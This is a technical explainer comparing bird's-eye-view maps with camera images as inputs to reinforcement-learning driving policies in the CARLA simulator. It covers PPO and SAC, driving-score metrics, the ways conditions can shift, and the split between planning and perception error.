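# Bird's-eye-view and camera inputs for learned driving policies, and how the choice affects the robustness of reinforcement-learning agents

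## Driving policies, reinforcement learning and what robustness means

A driving policy is a function that turns what a vehicle observes into steering, throttle and brake, or into a short planned path that a simpler controller follows. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules that an engineer wrote for each situation. Designers choose the network's input, commonly either a top-down map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view, or images from the vehicle's cameras. Robustness is the extent to which a policy still drives well when conditions differ from those in training. Much of the research on robustness concerns reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator because errors can cause crashes.

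### States, observations and rewards

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling down a residential street at 30 km/h, and a child behind a van at the right-hand kerb is about to run into the road. In the paper that introduced CARLA, the most common simulator in this research, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) give a child running onto the road as an example of a test too dangerous to stage with a real car.

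Researchers usually model driving as a Markov decision process. *Sequence of Expert* (2025), a paper on planners that imitate experts, defines this as a state space, an action space, transition dynamics and a reward. The state contains everything that affects what happens next, including the position and speed of the car, the van and the child, the shape of the road, and the signals. The action is what the policy does, which in CARLA is three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, the child will probably cross safely if the car brakes now, but probably won't if the car holds its speed. The reward is a number that scores each step for safety, progress and comfort.

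A real car never has the full state, only an observation, which makes the process *partially observable*. The front camera produces the same image of a street whether or not a child is hidden behind a parked van, so a policy that uses only the current image must take the same action in both cases. The best it can do is compromise, for example by slowing down beside every parked van. Memory helps a little, because a policy that receives a history of observations can tell the two cases apart if the camera recorded the child walking behind the van two seconds earlier.

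*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) expresses the observation as a function of the simulator's state. The simulator stores the boxes around road users, the lines of the road map and the traffic lights. It can turn the same state into either a list of coordinates or a picture from the driver's position, so only the observation function differs between the two.

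Dosovitskiy's group used a reward with five terms. Speed and distance travelled towards the goal increased it, while collision damage and overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane reduced it. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. At each step the agent earns the share of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode with a small deduction, so an agent that hits the child loses everything it could have earned on the rest of the route. Jaeger's group had found that a popular older reward, given for matching a desired speed, sometimes produced policies that waited at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned the full speed reward and red lights in CARLA last a long time.

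### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning starts from recorded situations and the actions an expert took in them. It adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its actions and the expert's, and needs no reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise its expected return, the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The important difference is that imitation learning averages over the expert's situations, while reinforcement learning averages over those that the policy itself brings about.

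Suppose the expert always passed the van with a metre to spare. An imitating policy makes a small error and ends up thirty centimetres closer. The recordings contain few examples from that position, so each further error is likely to be larger. Rowe and colleagues describe these compounding errors as intrinsic to copying recorded driving and argue that more recordings alone do not remove them. A reinforcement-learning policy drifts towards the van during training, scrapes it, and loses reward. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an intermediate method in which the learner drives and an expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

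Learning by trial and error takes a lot of data. Dosovitskiy's group trained for 10 million simulation steps, equivalent to about 12 days of non-stop driving, and considered that limited by the standards of the field. Jaeger's group used 300 million. When a large network processes images, every step also takes a lot of computation, and Rowe's group judged that reinforcement learning directly from images would take too much to be practical for the models they wanted to train. The choice of input therefore affects how much practice a policy can get, as well as what information it receives.

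Reinforcement learning also deals with only one source of unfamiliar situations, the policy's own mistakes. For example, a year of training in one sunny town doesn't expose a policy to snow.

### How PPO and SAC update a policy

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA and found that more than 80% relied on model-free methods, which learn from experience without first building a model of the transition dynamics. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are two of the most common. Both train an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward.

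Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, PPO drives with the current policy and records what happens. For every recorded action it estimates an advantage A, roughly how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where the clip function holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy braked beside the van with probability 0.30 and braking turned out well, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.36. The algorithm makes several passes over the batch, discards it and collects new driving data. On seven simulated robot tasks,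 scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

SAC, as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores each step in a buffer and trains on the stored steps repeatedly, so it usually needs less driving than PPO. The critic estimates the value Q of taking a given action in a given state. Training moves Q towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Common versions train two critics and use the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The actor then shifts towards actions with a high Q. SAC also adds α times the actor's entropy to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how spread out the actor's choices are, and α sets how much it counts relative to the reward. If braking and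 steering wide of the van are equally good, the actor keeps using both instead of settling early on one.

PPO sums the rewards that the agent collected, whereas SAC relies on the critic's step-by-step predictions. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that SAC would have more trouble with a reward that gives as little guidance as theirs, though they did not test this. An advantage for one input under PPO may therefore not carry over to SAC.

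### CARLA and the driving score

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. A researcher can place cameras anywhere on the simulated car and can also get the exact location of every moving object, even those hidden from the cameras. CARLA supports closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test replays a recording and checks only whether the policy's outputs match the expert's, so a small steering error doesn't affect later observations.

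The usual measures come from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition on fixed routes. Route completion R is the percentage of the route that the agent covers. The infraction penalty P starts at 1 and falls with each offence. The driving score is R × P. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ counts the offences of type j and the coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign.

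Suppose the car swerves around the child, hits an oncoming car, later runs a red light, and stops permanently after 80% of the route. Then P = 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) ≈ 0.476, and the driving score is 80 × 0.476 ≈ 38.1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* instead multiplied fixed factors of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light, which gives P = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and a score of 33.6 for the same drive.

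Version 2.0 kept the multiplying rule, but CARLA replaced it in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score higher by stopping early. For example, an agent that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route would score 0.6 out of 100 under the old rule if it finished, and 7.2 if it stopped after a fifth of the route. Under the new rule, it would score 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping at the same point. The organisers advise against comparing scores from before and after the change.

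A driving score can also obscure serious failures. An agent that finishes a route but hits one pedestrian still gets 50. Papers therefore tend to report a collision rate too, either per kilometre or as the share of test drives that end in a crash, and the two are easy to confuse. An agent can avoid collisions by staying parked, so the collision rate needs to be reported alongside route completion.

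Chance and training settings also affect the driving score. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier PPO agent, with its original settings, its average score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between training runs that differed only in their random seed. With better settings it reached 34. When they then raised the mini-batch size, the number of samples used in each update, from 256 to 1,024, the score fell to 2. The input was the same throughout, so a ten-point gap between a map-based agent and a camera-based agent, each trained once, is weak evidence that the input made the difference.

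### What can change between training and use

Some changes alter only the observation and leave the street as it was. Night, rain or an unfamiliar paint colour on a van changes the *appearance* of the scene. A different *sensor placement*, such as a camera mounted twenty centimetres higher, shifts every object to different pixels in the image.

Other changes are in the world itself. A new town has a different *road layout*, with narrower lanes or a roundabout where the training town had crossroads. *Traffic behaviour* changes when drivers cut in more closely or the child runs faster than any pedestrian did in training.

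Somebody may also choose changes to cause a failure. In an *adversarial scenario*, a tester or a search algorithm picks the moment when the child starts to run so that the policy has the least chance of stopping. SafeBench is one collection of such tests. An *observation attack* leaves the traffic unchanged and alters the input, for instance by changing pixels so that the child disappears from a perception network's output.

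How much a policy's performance drops depends heavily on which condition changes, so a claim that a policy is robust means little unless it specifies the change. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) trained camera policies to reproduce steering and throttle, then changed one condition at a time in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real roads. Going from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, reduced performance by about 31% each, while moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. The losses from combined changes did not simply add up. Some pairs partly cancelled out, while changing season and time of day together was especially harmful. These policies were trained by imitation, so the percentages may not transfer to reinforcement-learning agents, but those agents are probably also affected much more by some changes than by others.

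Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that popular CARLA benchmarks reuse their training scenarios at test time, so a high score may reflect memorization rather than robustness to change. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a single unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

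### Three measures of robustness

Even with the change fixed, there are at least three reasonable ways to score a policy. One is its *performance under the changed conditions*, averaged over them. Another is the *drop* from normal conditions, in points or as a percentage of the normal score. The third is the *worst case*, the lowest score in any of the conditions. Here are invented driving scores for two agents:

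| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 90 | 60 |
| Night | 75 | 54 |
| New town | 72 | 52 |
| Adversarial traffic | 30 | 44 |
| Average under change | 59 | 50 |
| Drop from normal | 31 points (34%) | 10 points (17%) |
| Worst case | 30 | 44 |

Agent A has the better average performance under changed conditions, while Agent B has the smaller drop in performance and the better worst case, so which is more robust depends on the measure. Someone riding through an ordinary mix of night and unfamiliar streets should prefer A, but someone worried about the child behind the van might well prefer B.

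A policy can lose little of its score under unfamiliar conditions and still drive worse than one that loses more. On the paired routes of Gerstenecker and colleagues, the driving score of TCP, which uses a single front camera, fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5. The score of TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, fell by 9.5%, from 83.3 to 75.4, but remained far higher than TCP's. TCP already drove badly, so it had little score to lose. The size of the drop also depends on the metric. The share of routes completed successfully fell by 19.7% for TCP, almost as much as the 22.2% fall for TransFuser++.

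The worst case found also depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. A tester who tries ten starting moments for the child will usually find a milder failure than one who tries ten thousand. The lowest recorded score shows that a policy can do at least that badly, but not how much worse it can do.

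## What a bird's-eye view and a camera image tell the policy

Researchers use the term "bird's-eye view" for at least three kinds of input, so two agents that both drive from a bird's-eye view may receive very different information. Even maps of the same kind differ in what they show, how far they extend, and whether they include directions to the destination.

### Three meanings of "bird's-eye view"

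A *ground-truth bird's-eye view* is a top-down image drawn from the simulator's own records. A program looks up the position of every vehicle, pedestrian, road edge and traffic light, and paints them onto a grid around the car. The image is semantic, meaning each pixel's value stands for a category such as "road" or "vehicle" rather than a colour. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), for example, gives its reinforcement-learning agent a grid of 224 × 224 pixels made from CARLA's labels. Everything in the image is in the correct place because the positions come from the simulator. A real car has no such records, and *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which trains imitation policies on bird's-eye images from CARLA, notes that a deployable system would need a separate model or a map-based process to build the images from real sensors.

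A *predicted bird's-eye view* has the same format, but a perception network estimates it from cameras or other sensors. The network can place a parked van a metre too far away or miss a child. In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) trained such a network to replace parts of a ground-truth map.

*Bird's-eye-view features* share the top-down layout, but each grid cell holds numbers that a network has learned to compute from sensor data. These numbers have no preassigned meanings, such as "pedestrian". *Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a reinforcement-learning agent on such features and decodes them into semantic images so that people can inspect them. The decoded images were poor when the feature network had trained only on nuScenes, a dataset of real-road recordings, but became clearer after reinforcement learning in CARLA.

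A single paper sometimes mixes these meanings. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces the bird's-eye view as something a network can learn by merging camera, laser and radar data. Its experiments, however, use CARLA's *privileged information*, meaning facts that a simulator can supply but a deployed car's sensors cannot.

### Cameras, object lists and lidar grids

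Camera input is one or more perspective colour images, which the policy receives without their first being converted into a hand-defined map. The policy's inner layers may still compute something like a map, but no designer specifies its contents.

An object list holds many of the same facts as a ground-truth map, but as coordinates, with one row for each road user's position, heading and speed. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, decided against a list because their policy network needed a fixed-size array. The number of road users keeps changing, and the shape of a road network is hard to fit into such an array. An image stays the same size however many cars it contains.

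Lidar is a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and software can sort the measured points into a top-down grid. In *Supplementary Material for TransFuser*, Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022) call this grid a bird's-eye-view representation too, and their network combines it with a 704 × 160 pixel camera image. A lidar grid shows that something solid occupies a spot but not whether it is a van or a hedge, and it has no points from surfaces hidden behind that object. In their survey, Delavari and colleagues put semantic maps and lidar grids under one heading.

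Front-view images can also carry semantic labels. The policy in *InDRiVE* (2025) receives a 128 × 128 pixel front-view image in which CARLA has replaced the natural colours with category colours. The labels are perfect, but a van in the image still hides whatever is behind it. Replacing an ordinary camera image with a ground-truth map therefore changes the viewpoint, the labelling and the access to hidden objects at once. If the map-based agent drives better, we can't tell from that result alone which change was responsible.

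### The maps of Chen and colleagues and of Roach

The map that Chen's group designed covers a 40 m × 40 m square. The car faces upwards, halfway across and 8 m from the bottom edge, so the map reaches 32 m ahead. Roads are grey on a black background, and a thick blue line marks the route. Green boxes mark other road users and red boxes mark the car itself, with darker shades for earlier positions. The program draws the image at 256 × 256 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64, so each pixel in the final image is 0.625 m wide. A typical car occupies about 7 × 3 pixels, and a pedestrian occupies less than one.

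The map shows cars, bicycles and pedestrians as boxes of the same colour and leaves out traffic lights. That was probably enough detail for the task, getting through a busy roundabout. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, reduced the map to 64 numbers, which were the policy's only input. The rebuilt images looked close to the originals. Chen and colleagues describe the boxes as the output of object detection, so the same format would suit a ground-truth or predicted map.

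Roach, the PPO agent that Jaeger's group later retrained, uses a more detailed map. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) draw it from the simulator's exact state at 192 × 192 pixels, with 5 pixels to the metre, so it covers a 38.4 m square. The car is 40 pixels above the bottom edge, which leaves 8 m behind it, 30.4 m ahead and 19.2 m on either side. The map has 15 greyscale layers, called channels, so it can show several things at the same spot, such as a vehicle, the road and the planned route.

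| Number of channels | Content | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drivable road | The area open to vehicles |
| 1 | Planned route | The path the car should follow |
| 1 | Lane markings | White for solid lines, grey for broken ones |
| 4 | Vehicles and cyclists | White boxes, at four moments |
| 4 | Pedestrians | White boxes, at four moments |
| 4 | Traffic lights and stop signs | Stop lines and stop-sign areas, at four moments: brightest for red lights and stop signs, medium for yellow, darker for green |

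The four moments are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds ago and the present. The policy can compare them to work out speeds, which a single image doesn't show. A car travelling at 6 m/s moves 15 pixels between consecutive channels. Jaeger and colleagues dropped the past frames in their agent and used the brightness of each box to encode speed, which saves memory. Roach also receives six numbers for its steering, throttle, brake, gear and speed in two directions. A real car can measure all of these easily, so Özsüer and colleagues don't count them as privileged.

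### A typical multi-camera input

Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020), in *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios*, trained agents on the same tasks with several types of input. Their camera version has four cameras that face forwards, backwards, left and right, each with a 90° field of view, so together they cover the full circle. Each camera produces an image of 384 × 160 pixels. Many other agents receive much less visual input. Delavari's survey includes several that use a single front camera, one of them with four successive greyscale images of only 84 × 84 pixels. Researchers often add the car's speed as an input, and many found that such measurements made training more stable.

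A map can be similar in size to camera input. The four colour images contain 4 × 384 × 160 × 3 = 737,280 numbers, and Roach's map contains 192 × 192 × 15 = 552,960. The two inputs differ mainly in what makes the numbers change. When the sun goes behind a cloud, nearly every number in the camera images changes, while the map stays the same.

### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

With an ideal lens, an object of size s at distance d spans f × s / d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. CARLA's *Sensors reference* defines a camera's field of view θ as the horizontal angle, so an image W pixels wide has f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2). For these cameras, W is 384 and θ is 90°, so f is 192. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, standing 30 m in front of the camera, is therefore 192 × 1.7 / 30 ≈ 11 pixels tall and 192 × 0.5 / 30 ≈ 3 pixels wide.

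On Roach's map, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide would span 2.5 pixels at any distance. Zhang and colleagues double the size of pedestrians and make each pedestrian's box at least 8 pixels wide and long, so this pedestrian takes up 1.6 m of road in the policy's input. Enlarging the boxes let them use a smaller network, and they expected it to add some caution around vulnerable road users.

The table compares the pedestrian's size in five inputs. The 900-pixel camera belongs to a policy that Zhang's group trained to imitate Roach. The map sizes are at true scale, before any enlargement.

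| Input | At 10 m | At 30 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, 384 pixels wide, 90° | 33 × 10 pixels | 11 × 3 | 5 × 2 |
| Camera, 900 pixels wide, 100° | 64 × 19 | 21 × 6 | 11 × 3 |
| Map of Chen and colleagues, 64 × 64 | 0.8 across | 0.8 across | Off the map |
| Roach's map | 2.5 across | 2.5 across | Off the map |
| Map of Jaeger and colleagues | 1 across | 1 across | 1 across |

The camera shows nearby objects in far more detail than the bird's-eye view, but it is much worse at conveying distance. On a flat road, the pedestrian's feet appear f × h / d pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height. For the 384-pixel camera mounted 2 m up, that is 12.8 pixels at 30 m. An error of one pixel then changes the estimated distance by about 2.5 m, compared with about 0.3 m for a pedestrian 10 m away. Height in the image is also an ambiguous cue to distance, since a child 1.1 m tall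 at 19 m looks as tall as the adult at 30 m. On Roach's map, by contrast, each pixel covers 0.2 m of road at any distance.

The map's weakness is that it ends 30.4 m ahead of the car. Roach's reward encourages a top speed of 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h, and at that speed the car takes five seconds to cover this distance. At 80 km/h it takes about 1.4 seconds. Braking hard at 7 m/s² from 80 km/h takes about 35 m, so the car would hit a stationary obstacle even if it braked as soon as the obstacle appeared on the map. An oncoming car at the same speed would meet it 0.7 seconds after appearing. A camera image has no such cut-off, and a car 1.8 m wide is still about 3 pixels wide at 100 m.

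For routes where other traffic reached 80 km/h, Jaeger's group extended the bird's-eye-view map to 78 m ahead, 50 m behind and 64 m to each side, which gives 3.5 seconds of warning at that speed. To keep the image at 256 × 256 pixels, they reduced the scale to 2 pixels per metre, so a pedestrian at true scale is one pixel wide. In a comparison with 10 million training steps, vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but the driving score also fell, from 41 to 31. The group had removed most of the planned route from the map at the same time, and the agent often took wrong turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of range.

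### What the inputs leave out

Roach's map draws each vehicle as a white box, without brake lights or indicators, so the policy can detect braking only from the spacing of past boxes. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², its brake lights come on immediately, but after half a second its box is only 0.5 m, or 2.5 pixels, behind where it would otherwise have been. A police officer holding up a hand is drawn as the same box as someone waiting for a bus. The road channel is identical for dry asphalt and ice, and the map doesn't show height, so a low kerb and a wall could look alike.

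A map also omits any class of object that has no channel. For highway lane changes and roundabouts, Osiński and colleagues used cameras alongside a map with five channels, for the road, lanes, centre lines, other vehicles and the car itself. A pedestrian in plain view would not appear on this map.

Many of these omissions are design choices rather than consequences of the top-down view. The newer map from Jaeger's group has channels for static objects and speed signs, and its vehicle channel includes brake lights, indicators, emergency lights and open doors. But designers have to anticipate and add each detail, and on a real car a perception network would then have to detect it.

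Cameras record many of these details without anyone planning for them, but they miss anything hidden behind another object or outside the field of view, and they don't record exact distances. Which input is more informative depends on the situation, as three difficult cases show.

Roach's map shows an ambulance with its lights flashing as the same white box as a delivery van of equal size, so the policy gets no signal to give way. The map from Jaeger's group gives the ambulance a special marking. In the 384-pixel camera image, a light bar 1.2 m wide is about 8 pixels wide and 1 pixel high at 30 m. The policy needs several images because a single one may be taken between flashes. An ambulance approaching from behind appears only if the car has a rear camera. The policy also has to learn from training what the lights mean.

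Suppose a child is hidden behind a parked van as a car approaches at 30 km/h. A ground-truth map that includes every pedestrian in the simulator's records still shows the child. The child appears on Roach's map 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the spot, and the past frames show which way the child is moving. If the child steps clear of the van when the car is 10 m away, the camera policy has 1.2 seconds. The extra 2.4 seconds come entirely from privileged information. A map predicted from the same cameras has the same top-down view, but its network can at best predict that somebody might be behind the van, or retain the position of a child who walked there earlier.

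If a mattress is lying on the road, Roach's map still shows the road ahead as clear, because it has no channel for debris. The static-object channel in the newer map would help if the simulator's records include the mattress, but a perception network on a real car might have no category for it. In the camera image, a mattress 2 m wide and 0.3 m high covers about 13 × 2 pixels at 30 m, but a policy that never encountered debris in training may ignore them. A lidar grid can show the mattress without a category for it, because the grid records where the laser reflects, although an object this low returns few points at a distance.

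### Directions and stop zones

Maps usually also contain instructions, which no camera could record. In Roach's map, the planned route is a path drawn along the road to the next target. Software computes this path from CARLA's internal road network. It shows the policy which lane to take and where to turn, much like a very precise satellite navigation system. This helps with navigation rather than perception, since even a perfect view of the street doesn't show where the passenger wants to go.

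Roach's map also marks the area that each traffic light or stop sign controls. Özsüer's group calls this area a *stop zone*, a stretch of road where the car must not move while the signal forbids it. The map shows whether the car has obeyed a stop sign, because the sign's area disappears once the car has come to a full stop. To get the same information about a traffic light from a camera image, a policy has to find the light, recognise its colour, decide whether it applies to the car's own lane, and judge where to stop. The light can be far from the stop zone, especially in the United States, where it often hangs on the far side of the junction.

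Designers can supply directions in other ways. *DriveVLM-RL* gives the route as the coordinates of the next 15 points, 2 m apart, instead of drawing it in the image. Osiński's agents receive a simple command such as "turn right", and the policy in *InDRiVE* gets no directions. These differences affect driving. Jaeger's group noticed that their policy mostly steered by the route channel when it was available and seemed to ignore the road and lane markings. If a map-based agent has a route drawn on the road and a camera-based agent has only a turn command, the difference in directions may explain part of any performance gap between them.

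## The argument that a bird's-eye view makes a policy more robust

The case for giving a policy a map rests on four premises. A map removes details of appearance that don't matter for driving. It shows positions in the coordinates in which the car moves. Reinforcement learning needs fewer samples to learn from a map. Maps also take little compute to simulate, so a policy can train in more situations. If these premises hold, a map-based policy should cope better than a camera-based one when conditions change. Each premise has some merit, but most of the supporting experiments used ground-truth maps, while a real car has to produce its own map.

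### Removing irrelevant appearance

Chen and colleagues argued that a front-view image mixes what matters for driving with the textures of roads and objects, the weather and the light, and that a policy generalises well only if its training data cover enough variation in all of them. Suppose training should cover 50 traffic situations, 5 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of light and 10 road surfaces. The combinations produce 50 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 10,000 different camera scenes, but only 50 different bird's-eye-view maps. A network doesn't have to see every combination, because it can learn that rain looks much the same on any street, but it still needs examples to learn this.

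A camera policy can also learn to respond to accidental cues. If pedestrians in training mostly stepped out on sunny streets, the policy may learn to brake when it is sunny, since doing so earned reward. A map-based policy can't make this mistake, because its input is the same in sun and cloud.

The same reasoning applies to the move from a simulator to real roads. A simulated street doesn't look much like a photograph of a real one, but the two could look alike on a map. For this reason, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021), in *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, trained PPO agents on top-down navigation maps alone. The agents trained on three short stretches of road in one CARLA town and were tested on unfamiliar stretches there and in a second town. They reached goals 100 m away in 82% of runs and goals 300 m away in 41%, although no training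 goal was more than 100 m away. So a map-based policy can handle some new layouts, at least on roads with no other traffic. But the study didn't include a camera-based agent for comparison or test its agents outside the simulator, so the smaller gap to reality remained an assumption.

One objection is that a real car needs a perception network to produce the bird's-eye view from camera images, and darkness, rain and glare affect that network just as they would affect a camera policy. If the network misses a van at night, the driving policy receives a view of an empty road, with no sign that anything is wrong. A camera policy would receive the dark image itself and could learn to slow down when visibility is poor.

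Defenders of the map can reply that the perception network is better suited to handling appearance. It can train on labelled recordings of real streets at night and in rain, without rewards or trial and error. Engineers can test it separately, and they can replace the cameras without retraining the driving policy. This is a good reply, but it weakens the premise, because the perception network still has to handle appearance. Although that network has better training data for the task, whether the whole car becomes more robust depends on how many errors it still makes.

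### Planning error and perception error

A little notation makes it easier to see what an experiment has measured. Let J(π, m) be the average driving score of policy π when it receives maps m. Write m\* for ground-truth maps, m̂ for predicted maps and J_max for the highest possible score. The loss of a map-based policy on a car with only sensors is then

J_max − J(π, m̂) = [J_max − J(π, m\*)] + [J(π, m\*) − J(π, m̂)].

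The first bracket is the *planning error*, the points the policy loses even with a perfect map. The second is the *perception error*, the further points it loses because the map is wrong. The equation is always true because it adds and subtracts the same term, but an experiment with ground-truth maps measures the planning error alone.

For example, the best CARLA agent that Jaeger and colleagues trained has a driving score of 64 with ground-truth maps, so its planning error is 36 points. They say that a perception system could realistically predict these inputs, "albeit at lower accuracy", but they didn't test this. If the score fell to 50 with predicted maps, the perception error would be 14 points and the total loss 50. A camera policy that scored 55 would then be the better choice for a real car, even though its score is nine points lower than the map-based agent's score with ground-truth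 maps.

The same split applies to a change in conditions. When night falls and the traffic stays the same, m\* doesn't change, so neither does the planning error. Only the perception error can grow. A map-based agent tested in CARLA at night with ground-truth maps is therefore guaranteed to show no drop in performance. A new town can increase both errors, because the driving policy and the perception network may both handle unfamiliar junctions badly.

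Perception error is measured in driving points lost rather than wrong pixels, so a hedge drawn a metre out of place may not add to it, while a child missing from the map can end the drive. The error also depends on the policy. A policy trained on faulty maps may learn to leave more room around parked vans, which reduces its perception error but could slow it down and so increase its planning error.

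### Why a predicted map can't add information

Information theory puts a limit on what a predicted map can contribute. Let S be the scene, X the camera images and M a map computed from those images. The mutual information I(S; X) measures, in bits, how much the images reduce uncertainty about the scene. The *data-processing inequality* states that if M depends on the scene only through X, then

I(S; M) ≤ I(S; X).

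The proof takes a few lines. The information that images and map hold together, I(S; X, M), can be written in two ways:

I(S; X) + I(S; M | X) = I(S; M) + I(S; X | M).

The vertical bar means "given". I(S; M | X) is zero, because anyone who already has the images learns nothing more about the scene from a map computed from them. I(S; X | M) can't be negative. So I(S; M) can't exceed I(S; X).

Suppose a child is equally likely to be behind a parked van or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the images are identical in both cases, they contain no information about whether the child is there, and neither does any map computed from them, however good the network. A ground-truth map contains the full bit only because it is privileged, meaning that the simulator draws it from the scene itself instead of from the images.

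A perception network followed by a map-based policy turns images into actions, so together they are a camera policy. The best possible camera policy must therefore be at least as good as the best possible policy that uses a predicted map. Any advantage of the predicted map has to come from easier learning, meaning that training finds a good policy more reliably with limited data and a network of limited size. That advantage may still be large. For example, a map that leaves out the colour of the sky saves the policy from having to learn to ignore it.

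For a fair comparison, X must include every input the perception network uses. A network that stores earlier frames, or combines the images with a street map, can output things that are not in the current image, but a camera policy could receive the same memory and map. The limit also holds when the perception network is trained on labels. The network learns from them how images relate to scenes, and designers can train a camera policy on the same labels as an extra task.

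*Efficient Learning of Urban Driving Policies Using Bird's-Eye-View State Representations* (Trumpp, Büchner and colleagues, 2023) compares PPO agents with a memory trained on nearly the same map contents in three formats. The best agent with a single greyscale image committed 3.65 infractions per kilometre, the best with a colour image 1.24, and the best with six separate channels 0.75. The formats aren't perfectly equivalent, since objects can cover each other in a single image, and each figure is the best of three runs. Even so, it seems that presenting much the same information in a different format can make a policy far easier to train.

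Privileged information, by contrast, changes what a policy learns to do. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on privileged information, in the form of exact lists of nearby road users, including hidden ones, and another on simulated camera images. It then deleted single road users from the input and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. When the deleted road user was completely hidden, the privileged policy reacted and the camera policy, as expected, did not. At blind corners that hid no one, the privileged policy accelerated, while the camera policy stayed as cautious as when a car was coming.

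In a ground-truth map, an empty space behind a van means that nobody is there, but in a map predicted from camera images, the space may hold someone the cameras didn't detect. A policy that learned on ground-truth maps to speed up past empty spaces will still do so when it switches to predicted ones, and better cameras in the same positions won't fix this. Designers can remove hidden objects from the training map, but they then lose some of the information that made the map so effective.

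### Positions in metres instead of pixels

Steering and braking depend on distances in metres, which a bird's-eye-view map shows to scale. Each pixel on the map covers the same length of road, while a pixel in a camera image covers more road the farther away that road is.

A bird's-eye view suits convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. A van has the same size everywhere on the map, so a filter that detects it 10 m ahead also works 30 m ahead. In a camera image, the van is a third as wide at 30 m as at 10 m, and the network has to learn both appearances. The map also stays the same if engineers mount the camera higher, provided that the perception network accounts for the change.

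However, a camera policy can learn the conversion. The camera is fixed to the car, so on a flat road each row of pixels below the horizon corresponds to one distance, which a network can learn given enough data. These distances change when the road slopes or the car tilts. If braking tips the 384-pixel camera from that example down by one degree, the feet of a pedestrian at 30 m move up by about 3.4 pixels, and a policy that assumed a level camera would judge the pedestrian to be 41 m away. But a perception network that assumed a level camera would also draw the pedestrian 41 m ahead on the map.

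A predicted map generally presents distances in a convenient form without making them more accurate. It may even make the driving policy worse, because a sharply drawn box looks equally certain wherever it is on the map.

Correct coordinates also don't help much with facts that the map shows poorly. Chen's group tested its agents in a busy roundabout, where the best one reached the goal in 58% of 50 attempts. Almost all the agents' failures were collisions with the vehicle in front. The group blamed the way the map showed speed, through boxes that faded with age, because the autoencoder sometimes lost the fading when it compressed the image. The six-channel agent of Trumpp and colleagues hit few vehicles but 0.54 pedestrians per kilometre, slightly more than agents that drove much worse overall. The researchers suspected that the pedestrians' boxes were too small and that pedestrians changed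 direction too suddenly.

### Fewer samples

A reinforcement-learning agent can train on only a limited number of samples, so an input that needs fewer of them to learn a task leaves more for varied situations. Chen and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. On an empty roundabout, their SAC agent with a compressed map usually reached the goal after 100 rounds of training, while an agent that used front-view images kept turning right and driving out of its lane. But the camera agent also used an older algorithm, DDPG, with a different network and a different way of exploring. It lacked the map agents' encoder, which was pretrained on 50,000 map images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the camera input or one of these other differences caused the failure.

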